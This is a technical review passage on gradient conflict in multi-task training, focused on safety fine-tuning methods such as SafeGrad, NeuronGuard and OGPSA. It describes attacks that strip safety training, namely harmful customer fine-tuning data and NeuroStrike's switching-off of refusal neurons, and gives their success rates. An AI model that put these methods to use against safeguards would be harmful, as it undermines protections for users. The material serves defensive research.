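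Parameters that only one term trains, such as those in its head, add nothing to the inner product of the two gradients but lengthen that term's gradient, which pulls the cosine towards zero. Suppose the shared parts of two gradients each have a length of 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5. If each gradient also has a part of length 3 in parameters of its own, the cosine over all the parameters is −0.05. A developer who wants to detect conflict should leave the heads out of the calculation.

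### Conflict at the best compromise

At the minimum of $L_1 + \beta L_2$, the combined gradient is zero, so $g_1 = -\beta g_2$. The two gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, unless both are zero.

The earlier example with one parameter and the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$ shows how this happens. At $\theta = 2$ the gradients are 4 and 2, so they have the same sign. Training with equal weights lowers $\theta$, and the gradients keep the same sign until $\theta$ reaches 1. Once $\theta$ falls below 1 they conflict, and at 0.5 they are 1 and −1 and cancel. In this example, conflict begins at the point where the models become Pareto-optimal. Rising conflict during training can therefore mean that the model has no improvements left that help both losses, which is not a fault in the training.

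This may be one reason why conflict is a poor predictor of model performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of task gradients with a negative cosine in each pass through the data, and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that more conflict was associated with worse optimisation of a task during training, but not with worse performance on new data.

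### A cosine needs a baseline

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.001 for a million parameters and 0.00003 for a billion.

Noise also moves the cosine toward zero. The gradient on one batch is the average gradient plus a random part that depends on the examples in the batch. If the random part is ten times as long as the average gradient, two batches for the same loss term have a cosine of about 0.01. Two terms with exactly opposite average gradients would have a cosine of about −0.01, which looks like no conflict. A useful baseline is therefore the cosine between different batches for the same term, measured on the same parameters.

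Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, suspected that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moves a safety-trained chat model back towards its pretrained version. To check, they compared each training example's gradient with the direction from the safety-trained parameters to the pretrained ones. The cosines over all the parameters were about 0.006, even where the team found significant correlations.

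They then kept only the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most. For one matrix in the last layer of a Qwen model, this raised the average cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients, and from 0.027 to 0.104 for those with mid-sized gradients. These larger cosines aren't stronger evidence, because chance alone typically produces cosines of about 0.03 with 1,000 parameters, and the correlation between the cosine and the size of the gradient fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.41.

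Bach and colleagues also interpret the sign of these cosines in a way that doesn't match their printed formulas. A training step goes against the gradient, so by those formulas a positive cosine means that the step leads away from the pretrained model, but they infer the opposite. Their code may define the direction the other way round. They did not compute the gradient of a safety term, so their results illustrate the measuring problem but don't show how often two loss terms conflict.

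### Unequal size without opposition

Rao and Rachuri made the most careful of these measurements in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026). They studied Janus-Pro, which uses one language model both to answer questions about images and to generate images. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that falls as the model favours a preferred response over a rejected one more strongly than it did before training. One DPO term used 1,300 pairs of answers about images, and the other used 288 pairs of images, each with one real photograph and one generated image.

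Before training, they computed each task's gradient for the shared LoRA adapters only, using 200 batches that each contained one pair per task.

| | 7 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the tasks | −0.0001 | −0.003 |
| Batches with a negative cosine | 47.5% | 79.8% |
| Length of the image-generation gradient relative to the other | about 14 times | about 11 times |

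For the larger model, the baseline cosine between gradients from consecutive batches of the same task averaged 0.0405 for answering questions and 0.0063 for generating images. With that much noise, exactly opposite average gradients would have produced a cosine of about −0.016 between the tasks. The measured value of −0.0001 is much closer to zero, which shows that the two average gradients are nearly at right angles. The cosine between tasks stayed around zero through 1,000 steps of training and showed no trend from the first layer to the last.

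The result for the smaller model is less clear. Rao and Rachuri describe its average cosine of −0.003 as within the range expected for unrelated directions, but the cosine was negative in 160 of 200 batches, and unrelated gradients would give a negative cosine in only about half. They report no same-task baseline for this model. If its baseline is similar to the larger model's, −0.003 is nearly a fifth of the way from zero to complete opposition, which is a real but moderate conflict.

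The gradients differ in length mostly because DPO sums the log-probabilities over tokens instead of averaging them, and an image in Janus-Pro takes 576 tokens while an answer takes 30 to 100. The token counts differ by a factor of about nine, so they don't explain the full factor of 14. Rao and Rachuri suggest that each image token also has a larger gradient. Single-pair batches probably exaggerate the imbalance too, because the image gradients are noisier and would shrink more when averaged. Based on the baselines above, batches of 64 pairs would reduce the factor from 14 to about 9.

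They then trained the larger model in several ways, with three seeds each. The understanding score, from 0 to 6, counts how many details from human captions the model mentions correctly. The image score measures how well a generated image matches its prompt.

| Training | Understanding | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 26.87 |
| Answers only | 2.75 | 26.82 |
| Images only | 2.50 | 26.74 |
| Both, equal weights | 2.49 | 26.93 |
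| Both, weights of 0.93 and 0.07 | 2.52 | 26.74 |

Weighting the two losses equally eliminated the gain in understanding. Their gradients barely conflicted, so conflict can't be the reason. The image loss had a much larger gradient, which took up nearly all of each step and left little for the understanding task. That gradient was also mostly useless. Even when the researchers trained on images alone, the image loss stayed at 0.691, close to the 0.693 of a model that can't tell preferred images from rejected ones.

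Rebalancing the weights restored little of the gain, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Rao and Rachuri tried three ways of rebalancing, and the understanding score ended only 0.01 to 0.04 above the untrained model's, compared with 0.26 above it after training on answers alone. None of these small gains is statistically significant. The training losses indicate that rebalancing let the model learn something, but much less than it learned without the image term. With weights of 0.93 on answers and 0.07 on images, the final combined loss was 0.578, which implies a loss of about 0.57 on answers if the image loss stayed near 0.69. With equal weights the loss on answers hardly fell from 0.69, while training on answers alone brought it down to 0.22. The measurements don't show why the model still learned less after rebalancing than it did from answers alone.

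### Counting opposite signs

The cosine summarises millions of parameters in one number. Some researchers instead count the parameters on which two gradients have opposite signs, so that one term would raise the parameter and the other would lower it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, used both measures on models trained to give the same answer however a user phrases a request. Each training example appeared in about five phrasings on average, and Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing. All these gradients come from the same language-modelling loss, so the study tests the measures but does not compare different loss terms.

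| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between phrasings | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Cosine of the least similar pair | 0.294 | 0.286 |
| Parameters with opposite signs | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Length lost by averaging the gradients | 19.7% | 17.5% |

Cosine similarity indicates no conflict here, since it is fairly high even between the gradients of the least similar phrasings. However, the gradients conflict in sign for more than half the parameters. Sadrieh concludes that they interfere in a way that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

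The two measures can differ this much because the sign count doesn't depend on the size of the entries. For example, the gradients (10, 1, −1, 1) and (10, −1, 1, −1) have opposite signs on three of the four parameters, but their cosine is 0.94 because the parameter on which they agree has by far the largest entries. A small gradient descent step on either loss would lower both.

Sadrieh's count also grows with the number of phrasings, because it includes a parameter if any two of them disagree. If the entries follow a normal distribution and every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.5, the expected share for $k$ gradients is $(k-1)/(k+1)$:

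| Gradients compared | Parameters on which at least two have opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |

Sadrieh's 57% and 64% are slightly below the value for five gradients, so the models show no more disagreement in sign than we would expect from their cosines.

The length lost by averaging is not a sign of harm either, because averaging always loses some length unless the gradients are identical. Five gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.543 between every pair have an average 20% shorter than each of them, which is almost exactly what Sadrieh measured in the smaller model. A step along that average still lowers the loss on every phrasing, at 63% of the rate of a step along that phrasing's own gradient.

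The sign count may still be useful for designing a training method. Sadrieh dropped the smallest entries, then averaged only those with the majority sign, which nearly halved the variation in the smaller Llama's scores across phrasings. However, this change to the training step could have helped for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't show that opposite signs were harmful.

Sadrieh's breakdown by layer is more informative than the totals, because a single cosine for the whole model can hide differences between layers. In the attention parts of the 8-billion-parameter model, the average cosine rises from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.60 in the last.

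### Safety and language modelling

The most direct measurement for safety comes from *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its chat model on their own data, which may include harmful requests with compliant answers. One loss term trains the model on the customer's data and the other keeps it safe on harmful prompts. *SafeGrad* reports the cosine between the two gradients as the harmful share of the data grows. When both terms have a weight of 1, the safety loss rises if the customer's gradient is longer than the safety gradient by more than the factor in the last column, which is calculated from the threshold above.

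| Harmful share of the customer's data | Cosine | Length needed for the safety loss to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | no length |
| 25% | −0.05 | 20 times |
| 50% | −0.09 | 11 times |
| 75% | −0.13 | 8 times |
| 100% | −0.16 | 6 times |

The trend is steady and makes sense. When all the customer's examples are harmful, the gradients should conflict, because one term trains the model to comply with harmful requests and the other trains it not to. The gradients show no sign of conflict when the data is harmless, which is the normal case for a developer who adds a safety term to a language-modelling loss.

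Yi and colleagues give no spread for these cosines and no same-task baseline, so noise may be masking a stronger opposition than −0.16. They also don't report the gradients' lengths, although they blame conflict for the failure of earlier defences. One of these defences mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as the harmful share of the data went from 5% to 25%. With 100 safety examples and 1,000 from the customer, the safety term has an effective weight of about 0.1. At a cosine of −0.05, the safety loss then rises if the customer's gradient is more than twice as long as the safety gradient. Such a difference in length is quite possible, but the harm would come from the low weight and the unequal lengths as much as from the conflict.

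A count of conflicting steps is weaker evidence than a cosine, because unrelated gradients would conflict in about half the steps. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronGuard* that task and safety gradients have negative inner products in "a large fraction" of training steps, but they show this in a graph and give no number.

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked at where in the model the conflict occurs. For every attention head in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared the gradient from refusing harmful prompts with the gradient from answering general-knowledge questions. The amount of conflict varied between heads. They also switched off each head in turn to see how much the model's general ability and its refusals depended on it, and combined the two measures into a risk score.

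Then they trained each model to be safer while changing only a quarter of its attention heads, either those with the highest risk scores or those with the lowest. The table gives scores averaged over three seeds.

| | General ability, before | High-risk quarter | Low-risk quarter | Safety, high-risk | Safety, low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
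| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9 | 54.8 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 19.3 | 32.5 | 70.2 | 65.1 |

The choice of attention heads clearly matters. Training the high-risk quarter lowered general ability by 10 to 22 points, while training the low-risk quarter lowered it by 3 to 5. But the risk score combines conflict with how much the model depends on each head, so these results don't show that conflict causes the damage. Cai and colleagues say that conflict alone isn't enough to make a head risky, and they report that the conflict measure by itself didn't predict the loss of ability. The combined score predicted it well, but each correlation is based on only four groups of heads per model.

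Gradient conflict is one of several possible causes when safety training makes a model less capable. Sun and colleagues, whose method assumes that conflict is an important cause, also list the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

All three studies that compare safety and task gradients use a safety term that trains the model's replies to harmful prompts. None measures the gradient of a safety classification loss, which reaches the shared layers through a separate head. That gradient may behave differently, because it shrinks towards zero as the head becomes accurate, while the language-modelling gradient on ordinary batches does not. A developer can check this without a full training run by computing both gradients in the shared layers for a few hundred batches. They can then compare the gradients' lengths, and compare the cosine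 between the two terms' gradients with the cosine between gradients of the same term on different batches.

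## Methods that adjust weights or gradients during training

When one loss term dominates or opposes another, a developer can change the loss weights by hand and train again. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many methods that make a correction at every training step instead. Some change the loss weights. Others compute a separate gradient for each term and alter the gradients before adding them.

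### Weights that follow the losses

The simplest method divides each loss by its value at the start of training. If the three losses start at 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, loss weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.83 make each contribute 1. This balance lasts only until the losses fall at different rates, so some researchers keep them balanced throughout training. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) do this outside language modelling in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*. They train networks to estimate the parameters of statistical models, and weight an extra loss so that it stays comparable in size to the main one.

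Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018) let training find the weights. Their method, uncertainty weighting, gives each term a number $\sigma_i$, which stands for the noise in that task's labels, and minimises

$$L = \sum_i \Big(\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\Big)$$

over the model's parameters and the $\sigma_i$ together. A large $\sigma_i$ lowers the term's weight, and the logarithm stops $\sigma_i$ from growing without limit. If a loss stays at $L_i$, the best value of $\sigma_i^2$ is $L_i$ itself, which gives the term a weight of $1/(2L_i)$. (The formula for classification losses differs slightly but leads to the same weight.) IMTL-L, a later method whose formula appears in Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gives each term a weight of $1/L_i$, so the balance between terms is the same.

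This rule works poorly for a safety classification loss. With a language-modelling loss of 2.0 and a safety loss of 0.5, the weights are 0.25 and 1. If the safety loss then falls to 0.05 while the language-modelling loss stays the same, the safety weight rises to 10. The unweighted gradient at the safety head's output shrinks from 0.39 to 0.05 as the head becomes accurate, but the weighted gradient grows from 0.39 to 0.49. The safety term therefore keeps changing the shared layers after the head has learned its task. With few safety examples, a low training loss may also mean that the model has memorised them, in which case the weight rises just as the term stops being useful.

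GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2018, balances gradients instead of losses. At each step it measures the length $G_i$ of each weighted gradient in a shared layer, usually the last one. It then adjusts the loss weights to bring each length closer to

$$\bar G \, r_i^{\alpha}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average length and $r_i$ compares the term's progress with that of the others. To get $r_i$, the method divides each loss by its starting value and then by the average of these ratios. Finally it rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of terms.

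Suppose the language-modelling gradient has length 1 and the safety gradient has length 14. With $\alpha = 0$, GradNorm makes the weighted gradients equally long, using weights of 1.87 and 0.13. If the language-modelling loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and the safety loss to 20%, the values of $r_i$ are 1.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighted language-modelling gradient should then be four times as long as the other, and the weights become 1.96 and 0.035. GradNorm thus reduces the weighted gradient of a loss that has fallen quickly, while uncertainty weighting maintains it. However, GradNorm doesn't distinguish a loss that is falling slowly from one that has little room left to fall. In fine-tuning, the language-modelling loss often starts near its lowest achievable value, so GradNorm would treat it as lagging throughout.

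A planned schedule needs no measurements. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used one for circuit breakers, the defence that moves harmful hidden states away from their old positions. If $p$ is the share of training completed, the weights are

$$w_{\text{harmful}} = C\Big(1-\frac{p}{2}\Big), \qquad w_{\text{harmless}} = C\,\frac{p}{2}$$

The harmless term penalises changes to the hidden states of ordinary text. The ratio between the two weights is 3 halfway through training, and they are equal at the end. Starting the harmless weight at zero makes sense because the model begins as an exact copy of the original, so there is no change to penalise yet. The developer still has to choose $C$ and the shape of the schedule, as with the decaying contrastive weight that Vompa and colleagues tested.

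### Changing the gradients

Sener and Koltun adapted an older procedure, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to neural networks. At each step, it looks for the shortest gradient that it can make by averaging the terms' gradients. For two terms, it finds the number $a$ between 0 and 1 that minimises the length of $a\,g_1 + (1-a)\,g_2$:

$$a = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}$$

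If the formula gives a value of $a$ below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses whichever of 0 and 1 is closer. For the earlier pair of conflicting gradients, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ for language modelling and $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ for safety, $a$ is 0.5 and the average is (0.25, 0.43). A small step against this average lowers both losses at the same rate. In general, a small step against the shortest average lowers every loss unless that average has length zero. In that case, no small step can improve all the terms at once, and training stops.

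MGDA needs no loss weights, but the compromise it reaches depends on where training starts. With the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, training from $\theta = 2$ ends at 1, where the second loss is zero, while training from $\theta = -1$ ends at 0, where the first loss is zero. MGDA has no setting that a developer could change to reach a point in between.

The algorithm also gives shorter gradients more weight. Suppose an accurate safety head has a gradient of length 0.01, at right angles to a language-modelling gradient of length 1. The language-modelling term then gets a weight of 0.0001, and with plain gradient steps its loss falls 10,000 times more slowly than it would alone. Sener and Koltun's code rescales the gradients first, as Kurin and colleagues point out.

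PCGrad, the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, leaves gradients alone unless they conflict, in which case it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1$$

and likewise for $g_1$. In the example the inner product is −0.5, so $g_2' = (-0.5, 0.87) + 0.5\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.87)$. A small step against this gradient lowers the safety loss and leaves the language-modelling loss unchanged. Projecting $g_1$ against the original $g_2$ gives (0.75, 0.43), and PCGrad takes a step against the sum, (0.75, 1.30).

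The plain sum of the two original gradients is (0.5, 0.87), which points in exactly the same direction. PCGrad only made the step 1.5 times as long. Kurin and colleagues prove the general result, that PCGrad amounts to changing the loss weights at every step. For two conflicting terms whose gradients have cosine $c$, the weights are

$$w_1 = 1+|c|\,\frac{\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert}, \qquad w_2 = 1+|c|\,\frac{\lVert g_1\rVert}{\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

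When conflicting gradients differ in length, PCGrad raises the weight of the shorter one more. If the language-modelling gradient has length 1, the safety gradient has length 14 and their cosine is −0.1, the weights are 2.4 and 1.007 respectively, which keeps the language-modelling loss from rising. But the safety gradient still accounts for nearly all of the step's length. PCGrad corrects the conflict in direction but does little about the difference in length, which was the larger problem in Rao and Rachuri's measurements.

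IMTL-G picks an update direction that makes the same angle with every loss's gradient. For each parameter, GradDrop randomly chooses a sign and discards the gradient entries with that sign. Random loss weighting draws new loss weights at random at every step.

### Two tests against a plain weighted sum

The papers that introduced these methods usually reported that the methods outperformed a weighted sum of the losses. In 2022, two groups tested this claim, and their results did not support it.

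Kurin and colleagues compared a plain sum of the losses, with every weight set to 1, against MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, GradDrop and random weighting. They ran every method in the same code and tuned the regularisation (measures that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely) separately for each. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces in photographs (CelebA), street scenes, and simulated robot tasks in sets of 10 and 50. No method consistently beat the plain sum, even on the street scenes, where one loss was about ten times the other.

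The special methods also take longer to train. On CelebA, PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as the plain sum, because it needs a separate gradient for each of the 40 attributes. On the 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop.

Kurin and colleagues think the special methods had looked better because they act as regularisers. Without other regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum of losses began to overfit sooner than these methods, but stopping training earlier let it match them. They also found that discarding gradient entries at random, regardless of sign, closely matched GradDrop, which counts against the idea that opposite gradient signs were the problem.

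Xin and colleagues asked whether any method that adjusts weights or gradients could beat a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. They trained 54 small models to translate English into French and Chinese, using nine data mixes and six learning rates, to trace the curve of best trade-offs that a weighted sum could reach. MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, IMTL and random weighting all ended up on the same curve. In most runs, the adaptive methods' implied loss weights hardly changed during training, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights.

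They repeated the comparison on CelebA. The table gives average error rates on the test images, in per cent, from both groups:

| | Kurin and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 9.1 | 9.23 |
| PCGrad | 9.07 | 9.35 |
| MGDA | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| GradDrop | 9.02 | not tested |

Xin and colleagues list five earlier papers in which the reported error for MGDA alone ranges from 8.25 to 10.82, a wider spread than between any two methods here. They attribute the spread to poor tuning. In their translation experiments, trying a different set of three learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the seed. A new method can therefore look better just because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the weighted sum.

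The two groups disagree only about the street scenes, where Xin and colleagues found that good results required a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss, whereas Kurin and colleagues did well with equal weights.

### Replies to the tests

Methods that adjust weights or gradients during training can spare developers a grid search over loss weights. Xin and colleagues call their own search computationally prohibitive, and few developers could train 54 large language models to choose one loss weight. But all of these methods still need a learning rate, and GradNorm needs a value for $\alpha$. Computing separate gradients also slowed translation training from about 12 steps a second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used that extra time to train a model with four times as many layers, it got better at both languages, which none of the special methods achieved. The compromise a method reaches may not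 be the one the developer needs. MGDA scored higher than PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but lower when the two languages counted equally.

Kurin and colleagues found that a plain sum of the losses, with no tuning of the weights, kept up with automatic methods on problems with 40 and 50 tasks. This weakens the case for automatic methods even when a loss has dozens of terms, which is too many for a grid search over the weights. A combined loss with three terms has few enough weights to search directly.

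A weighted sum can do better than methods that adjust weights or gradients during training even when one task has little data, as safety classification usually does. Xin and colleagues tested a similar imbalance by pairing French, which had 41 million training examples, with Romanian, which had 610,000. A weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages. The adjusting methods settled close to equal weights and did significantly worse on new text.

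The results may not hold for chat models, because Xin and colleagues' standard translation model had 120 million parameters and neither group fine-tuned a model that already had safety training. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data may also be unable to tune a weight, because it doesn't know in advance how much of each customer's data is harmful, and a weight that suits one customer may fail with another.

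### SafeGrad: protecting safety from a customer's data

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for this situation. At each step, it computes a gradient from the customer's data and another from the company's own safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects only the customer's gradient, and then adds the safety gradient with a weight $\rho$:

$$g_{\text{task}}' = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}, \qquad g = g_{\text{task}}' + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

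For a small plain gradient step, the safety loss then falls as fast as it would if the customer had supplied no data. However, the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling can bring back a component that raises the safety loss. The method does not protect the customer's task in the same way. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.5, 0.87), the task loss rises when $\rho$ is above 1.5, compared with 2 for a plain sum, so the developer still has to set a loss weight.

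Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 customer examples. A varying share of these were harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest came from SST2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Each defence that needed safety examples had 100. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe.

| Defence | 5% harmful data | 15% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
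|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Safety instruction added back after training | 3.7 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's harmful score hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, which is what a company needs when it does not know its customers. SafeGrad also reduced the harmful score from 53.1 to 2.9 on Llama 3 8B and from 45.5 to 5.8 on Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the five harmful shares that Yi and colleagues tested. Task accuracy on these models fell by about 0.3 points or less. When the customer's task was GSM8K mathematics, the Gemma model's accuracy was 66.2 with SafeGrad and 60.0 without any defence. Yi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

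Part of the improvement comes from SafeGrad's safety loss, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model on the safety examples instead of the usual cross-entropy on written refusals. Cross-entropy trains the model on one particular refusal, while KL divergence compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 31.5 with cross-entropy and 4.6 with KL divergence. According to Yi and colleagues, cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to come close.

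Their cost comparison, at a harmful share of 20%, makes it possible to follow the improvement in stages:

| Training | Harmful score | Task accuracy | GPU memory × time (GB-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.1 | 94.4 | 7.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.7 | 93.8 | not reported |
| SafeGrad with cross-entropy | 11.7 | 93.7 | 14.4 |
| SafeGrad with KL divergence | 4.4 | 93.5 | 27.7 |

SafeGrad adds the projection but also raises the safety weight, so either or both could explain the drop from 32.7 to 11.7. The mixed-in safety examples have an effective weight of only about 0.1, while SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it a weight of 1.

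The projection itself probably changes the balance less than that. On a conflicting step, SafeGrad's formula is the same as a weighted sum with a safety weight of

$$\rho + |c|\,\frac{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert}$$

With 25% harmful data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the safety gradient and the customer's gradient. At that cosine, the projection raises the safety weight from 1 to 1.05 if the gradients are equally long, and to 1.5 if the customer's gradient is ten times as long. The projection would have a much larger effect if the safety gradient were very short. This can happen early in training, because the model starts as a copy of the original, so the KL divergence starts at zero.

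Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 with the projection on. The harmful score fell from 4.40 to as low as 3.40, and task accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.8. At $\rho = 100$, the projection adds almost nothing to the weight, so that run was close to a plain weighted sum. It was about as safe as the others and lost one point of accuracy. This suggests that a large fixed weight on the KL loss, without the projection, might protect the model nearly as well, but they did not run that comparison.

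### NeuronGuard: correcting either gradient at random

NeuronGuard, from August 2026, also fine-tunes a chat model on a task while keeping it safe, but it defends against a stronger attacker, one who has a copy of the model and can find and switch off the neurons that respond most to harmful requests. Gao and colleagues switch off such neurons during training to prepare the model for this. Their safety loss has three terms: the loss on a refusal with the model intact, the same loss with 5% of the neurons in each layer switched off, and the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. They choose the neurons again every 200 steps because the model learns to refuse using other neurons.

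When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random and projects it against the other. Gao and colleagues reason that the random choice keeps either aim from consistently taking priority. They compared this method with two simpler versions on Llama 3.1 8B, again using SST2 as the task. NeuroStrike is the attack that switches off neurons.

| Treatment of the two gradients | NeuroStrike succeeds | Task accuracy |
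|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 80% | 59% |
| Project both, as in PCGrad | 22% | 66% |
| Project one at random | 4% | 92% |

This looks like the strongest evidence for projection in any of the safety papers, and it is the only direct comparison with a plain sum. But the results are hard to explain. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the random version's average step lies exactly halfway between the steps of the other two versions, so one would expect its results to fall between theirs too. Instead, it beats both by 26 points or more on task accuracy. An unlucky run probably doesn't explain this, because Gao and colleagues report averages over ten seeds. The randomness itself may help, or the two simpler versions may have needed different training settings.

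A task accuracy of 59% is little better than guessing between two labels, which suggests that the safety term was too strong for the plain sum. The obvious fix is to lower its weight, but Gao and colleagues tested the plain sum only with a weight of 1. They tried safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on the full method, where accuracy was 93%, 92% and 89%, and NeuroStrike succeeded 8%, 4% and 2% of the time.

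### Protecting general ability from safety training

Two other methods adjust the safety gradient when it conflicts with another gradient, to limit the damage that safety training can do to a model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions.

Sun and colleagues published OGPSA in February 2026. It computes a gradient on each of several small sets of general data, in most experiments one on helpfulness and one on truthfulness, and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions. Unlike PCGrad, it does this even when the gradients agree. If the general gradient is (1, 0), a safety gradient of (0.5, 0.87) becomes (0, 0.87), although the part removed would have helped both aims. The method therefore holds the general losses steady but cannot improve them.

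Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 10,000 safety examples and evaluated on three tests: StrongREJECT, which measures safety; IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions; and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 1 h 49 min |
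| Safety data with 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 4 h 5 min |
| Safety data with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 2 h 56 min |

The projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability but reduced safety by about three points. Mixing in general data did much worse, but it was a weak baseline. Sun and colleagues tested only one mix, with equal numbers of general and safety examples, and it lowered the IFEval score further instead of restoring it. They list stronger baselines with matched computation as future work.

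Their headline result comes from training the model in two stages, first on safe responses and then on preferences. The average gain over ten benchmarks was 33.98% without projection and 42.74% with it. This average uses relative changes, so a benchmark with tiny scores can dominate it. SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.53 to 3.03, accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point difference. The rise in IFEval from 51.9 to 64.0 in the same experiment is better evidence that the method works.

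The general gradients also have to be recomputed regularly during training. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps in preference training, the model scored 3.35 on SimpleQA. When they computed them only once, it scored 1.50, about the same as with no projection.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of each layer instead of a loss. Let $W$ be one of the layer's matrices and $K$ the inputs it receives when the model reads general text. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

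$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those inputs is the same as before. Suppose a layer computes one number from two inputs, with $W = (2, 3)$, and general text only ever produces the input (1, 0). The output is 2. Changing $W$ to (2, 2.5) leaves it at 2, but for a harmful request with the input (1, 1) the output drops from 5 to 4.5. Projecting the safety gradient so that it changes only the second number gives this kind of update.

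Real text uses every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore collected inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and treated a direction as unused if its measured use was below a threshold. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, using Llama Guard 4 to reward safe responses. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench. No score on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 0.1 points. On Llama 3 8B, the largest fall was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, so they would miss much of any rise in over-refusal.

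Reinforcement learning usually protects general ability with a KL penalty, an ordinary weighted loss term. Niu and colleagues compared their projection against training with this penalty, at its default weight of 0.1, and training without it. Without the penalty, the model became safe but lost general ability, and with it, the model kept its ability but was less safe. One would expect this trade-off between two settings of a loss weight, and a weight between 0 and 0.1 might have done better than either.

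The projection also requires the developer to set a threshold. Niu and colleagues report that a lower threshold preserves more ability but gives less safety, while a higher one does the reverse. A threshold may be easier to set than a loss weight, but the developer must still choose how to balance ability against safety.

### Which aim gives way

The four safety methods use almost the same geometry for different purposes, so a developer has to decide which aim to compromise on before choosing a method.

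| Method | Gradient it changes | What this protects | Closest comparison with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | The customer's task | Safety | Safety examples mixed in, at a weight of about 0.1 |
| NeuronGuard | Either, at random | Both, on average | Plain sum, at a weight of 1 |
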